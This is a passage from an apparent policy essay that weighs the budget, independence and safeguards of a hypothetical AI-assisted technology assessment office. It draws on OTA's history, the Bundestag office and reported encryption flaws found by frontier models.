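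Secrecy was sensible here because a published method might have let strangers break encryption before anyone had replaced it. But everybody else had to rely on official descriptions of the danger, which did not match. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how bad the problem was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

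Both warnings could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. If the companies had let an assessor see the findings, it could have made this clear by giving a rough probability and a date, without revealing the method.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. Their statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be right, but the companies were not the best judges because a pause would have stopped their own work. The NSA may not have been neutral either, because it can use weaknesses in other people's codes.

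An assessor that rented its models from these companies would have had trouble giving a third opinion. The companies had made their discoveries with unreleased models, so the assessor would have been working with weaker ones. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies made an exception, those safeguards would also obstruct a public body trying to work out how serious such an attack could be. A supplier would itself be doing some of the research most in need of assessment, and it could raise its prices or retire a model halfway through a study.

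### An illustration with OTA's last budget

OTA received $21.3 million for fiscal year 1995, its last full year. The rest of this example is invented. Suppose the office spent $12.8 million on analysis, $5.3 million on outside review and $3.2 million on briefing committees. Suppose also that AI would cut the cost of analysis by three-quarters, to $3.2 million. That saving is smaller than the one in *TasteVal* because an assessment also involves collecting unpublished information. The office could then do the same work for $11.7 million, $9.6 million less.

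How well the office could withstand a budget cut depends largely on who keeps the saving. If the office keeps it, Congress can cut the original budget by a third, roughly what Amo Houghton's rescue plan would have done, and the office will still have $2.5 million more than it needs. But appropriators might well take the saving first and cut the smaller budget by a third a few years later, which would leave the office with $7.8 million.

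| Millions of dollars | Before AI | After AI | After AI and a one-third cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 12.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Review | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Briefing | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 21.3 | 11.7 | 7.8 |

The last column assumes that the office still analyses everything and takes the whole cut from review and briefing, whose budget falls by 46 per cent. If it produces 50 reports a year, about OTA's normal output, it can afford to review and present only 27 of them properly. It publishes the other 23 with little beyond a model's analysis.

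A careful director would drop 17 reports and check the remaining 33 properly, which costs the same as publishing all 50 with less checking. But dropping a report saves only $64,000 of analysis, and a shorter list of publications looks bad at a budget hearing. Before AI, an office that lost a third of its money had to do fewer studies, and everyone could see it. A cheap AI assessor could publish the same number of reports while checking them less and less. Carter's missile-defence paper shows how much trouble one such report can cause.

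### Whether being cheap would protect it

The older offices suggest that a small budget is weak protection for an assessor, even though cutting its funding would save little. OTA and the Danish board were both cheap, and both lost their public money. The Bundestag office is cheap too, but the parties' shared control of it explains its survival better than its small budget does.

An assessor that saved money by replacing most of its analysts with models would also have fewer employees, contractors and panel members to defend it. The Office of Technology Assessment had thousands of outside advisers, and Congress still defunded it in 1995.

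An AI-based assessor would also be easier to copy. In 1995 it was hard to argue convincingly that other agencies could take over OTA's work, because they had no staff or money to spare. A future minister could truthfully say that any agency can rent the same models. A company that disliked a forecast could run the models with instructions that favoured its case and publish its own forecast the same day. Legislators would then see, say, 2 per cent from the assessor and 0.1 per cent from the company, with reasoning that looked equally thorough. Most of them could choose between the two only by asking who had paid for each.

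However, an assessor that is easy to copy would be harder to suppress. If a government closed it, a university could continue the work using the same published instructions. But the university would not have legal access to unpublished research, a funder with a duty to consider its findings, or the closed office's standing as a public body with a record of scored forecasts. A founding law should protect these, since the models are easy to replace.

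### Safeguards and what they cost

Multi-year funding would spare the assessor a yearly vote, as the Bundestag office's five-year contracts do. This protection is weaker in the United States, because Congress can take back money it has already granted. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to shield it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion of that money. Opponents still had to pass a law to cancel it, whereas OTA's opponents only had to leave its funding out of the annual spending bill. Five-year funding would also protect a bad assessor. The assessor's contracts with AI companies should be much shorter than its funding, since a model chosen in the first year would be badly out of date by the third.

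A board split evenly between the parties would be most useful for approving the models' standing instructions, and it would not need to vote on individual forecasts. Members could argue about whether to count foreign deaths, for example, before anyone knew which projects the answer would hurt. But an even split gives each party a veto. No party may hold more than three of the six seats on the US Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes for most decisions and has often deadlocked. The old instructions could stay in force during a deadlock, but then a mistaken instruction would survive for as long as one party liked its results. OTA's evenly split Board also did not prevent its closure.

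Using models from several suppliers would make it harder for one company to influence the forecasts or hold up the work. Cost is a minor obstacle, since three runs at the prices in *TasteVal* would total $846, less than a tenth of what one human expert cost. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because three competing companies would be handling other people's unpublished research. The assessor could instead download open models and run them on its own computers, where no supplier could alter or withdraw them. The best of these are some months behind the leading models and mostly come from China, so Congress would probably object. Agreement between different suppliers' models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may share mistakes.

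Publishing the assessor's methods would expose unannounced changes to its instructions, but it would also let applicants run those instructions themselves and reword a proposal until the forecast improved. The assessor would have to keep its test questions secret, because future models might learn the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn have not released their tasks for the same reason. METR's table of redactions is a reasonable model for handling other withheld material. The assessor would state what it had withheld, why, and whether its conclusion depended on it. It should make that statement itself, without needing approval from the company or ministry concerned.

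A legal duty to respond to the forecasts would do the most to increase their influence. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot regulate airlines or railways, but the transportation secretary must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. A similar law could require a research funder to respond to a forecast of serious harm before releasing the money. The funder could still go ahead, but it would have to give its reasons. It could not leave the forecast unread, as Congress could with OTA's reports, and later investigators would have a record of who decided what.

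The duty to answer the assessor's warnings would slow research down, sometimes needlessly. A funder that had to answer 1,044 warnings a year, nearly all of them false, would soon start sending standard replies. The law would therefore need a threshold, such as a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, and researchers whose projects came out just above it would want the models run again. The assessor would also have to justify delays by citing accidents that had not happened, whereas the transport board has physical evidence from real ones. The Bundestag office has avoided powerful enemies partly because no minister has to answer its reports. An assessor whose forecasts held up grants would quickly make enemies, including some with a say in its next budget.
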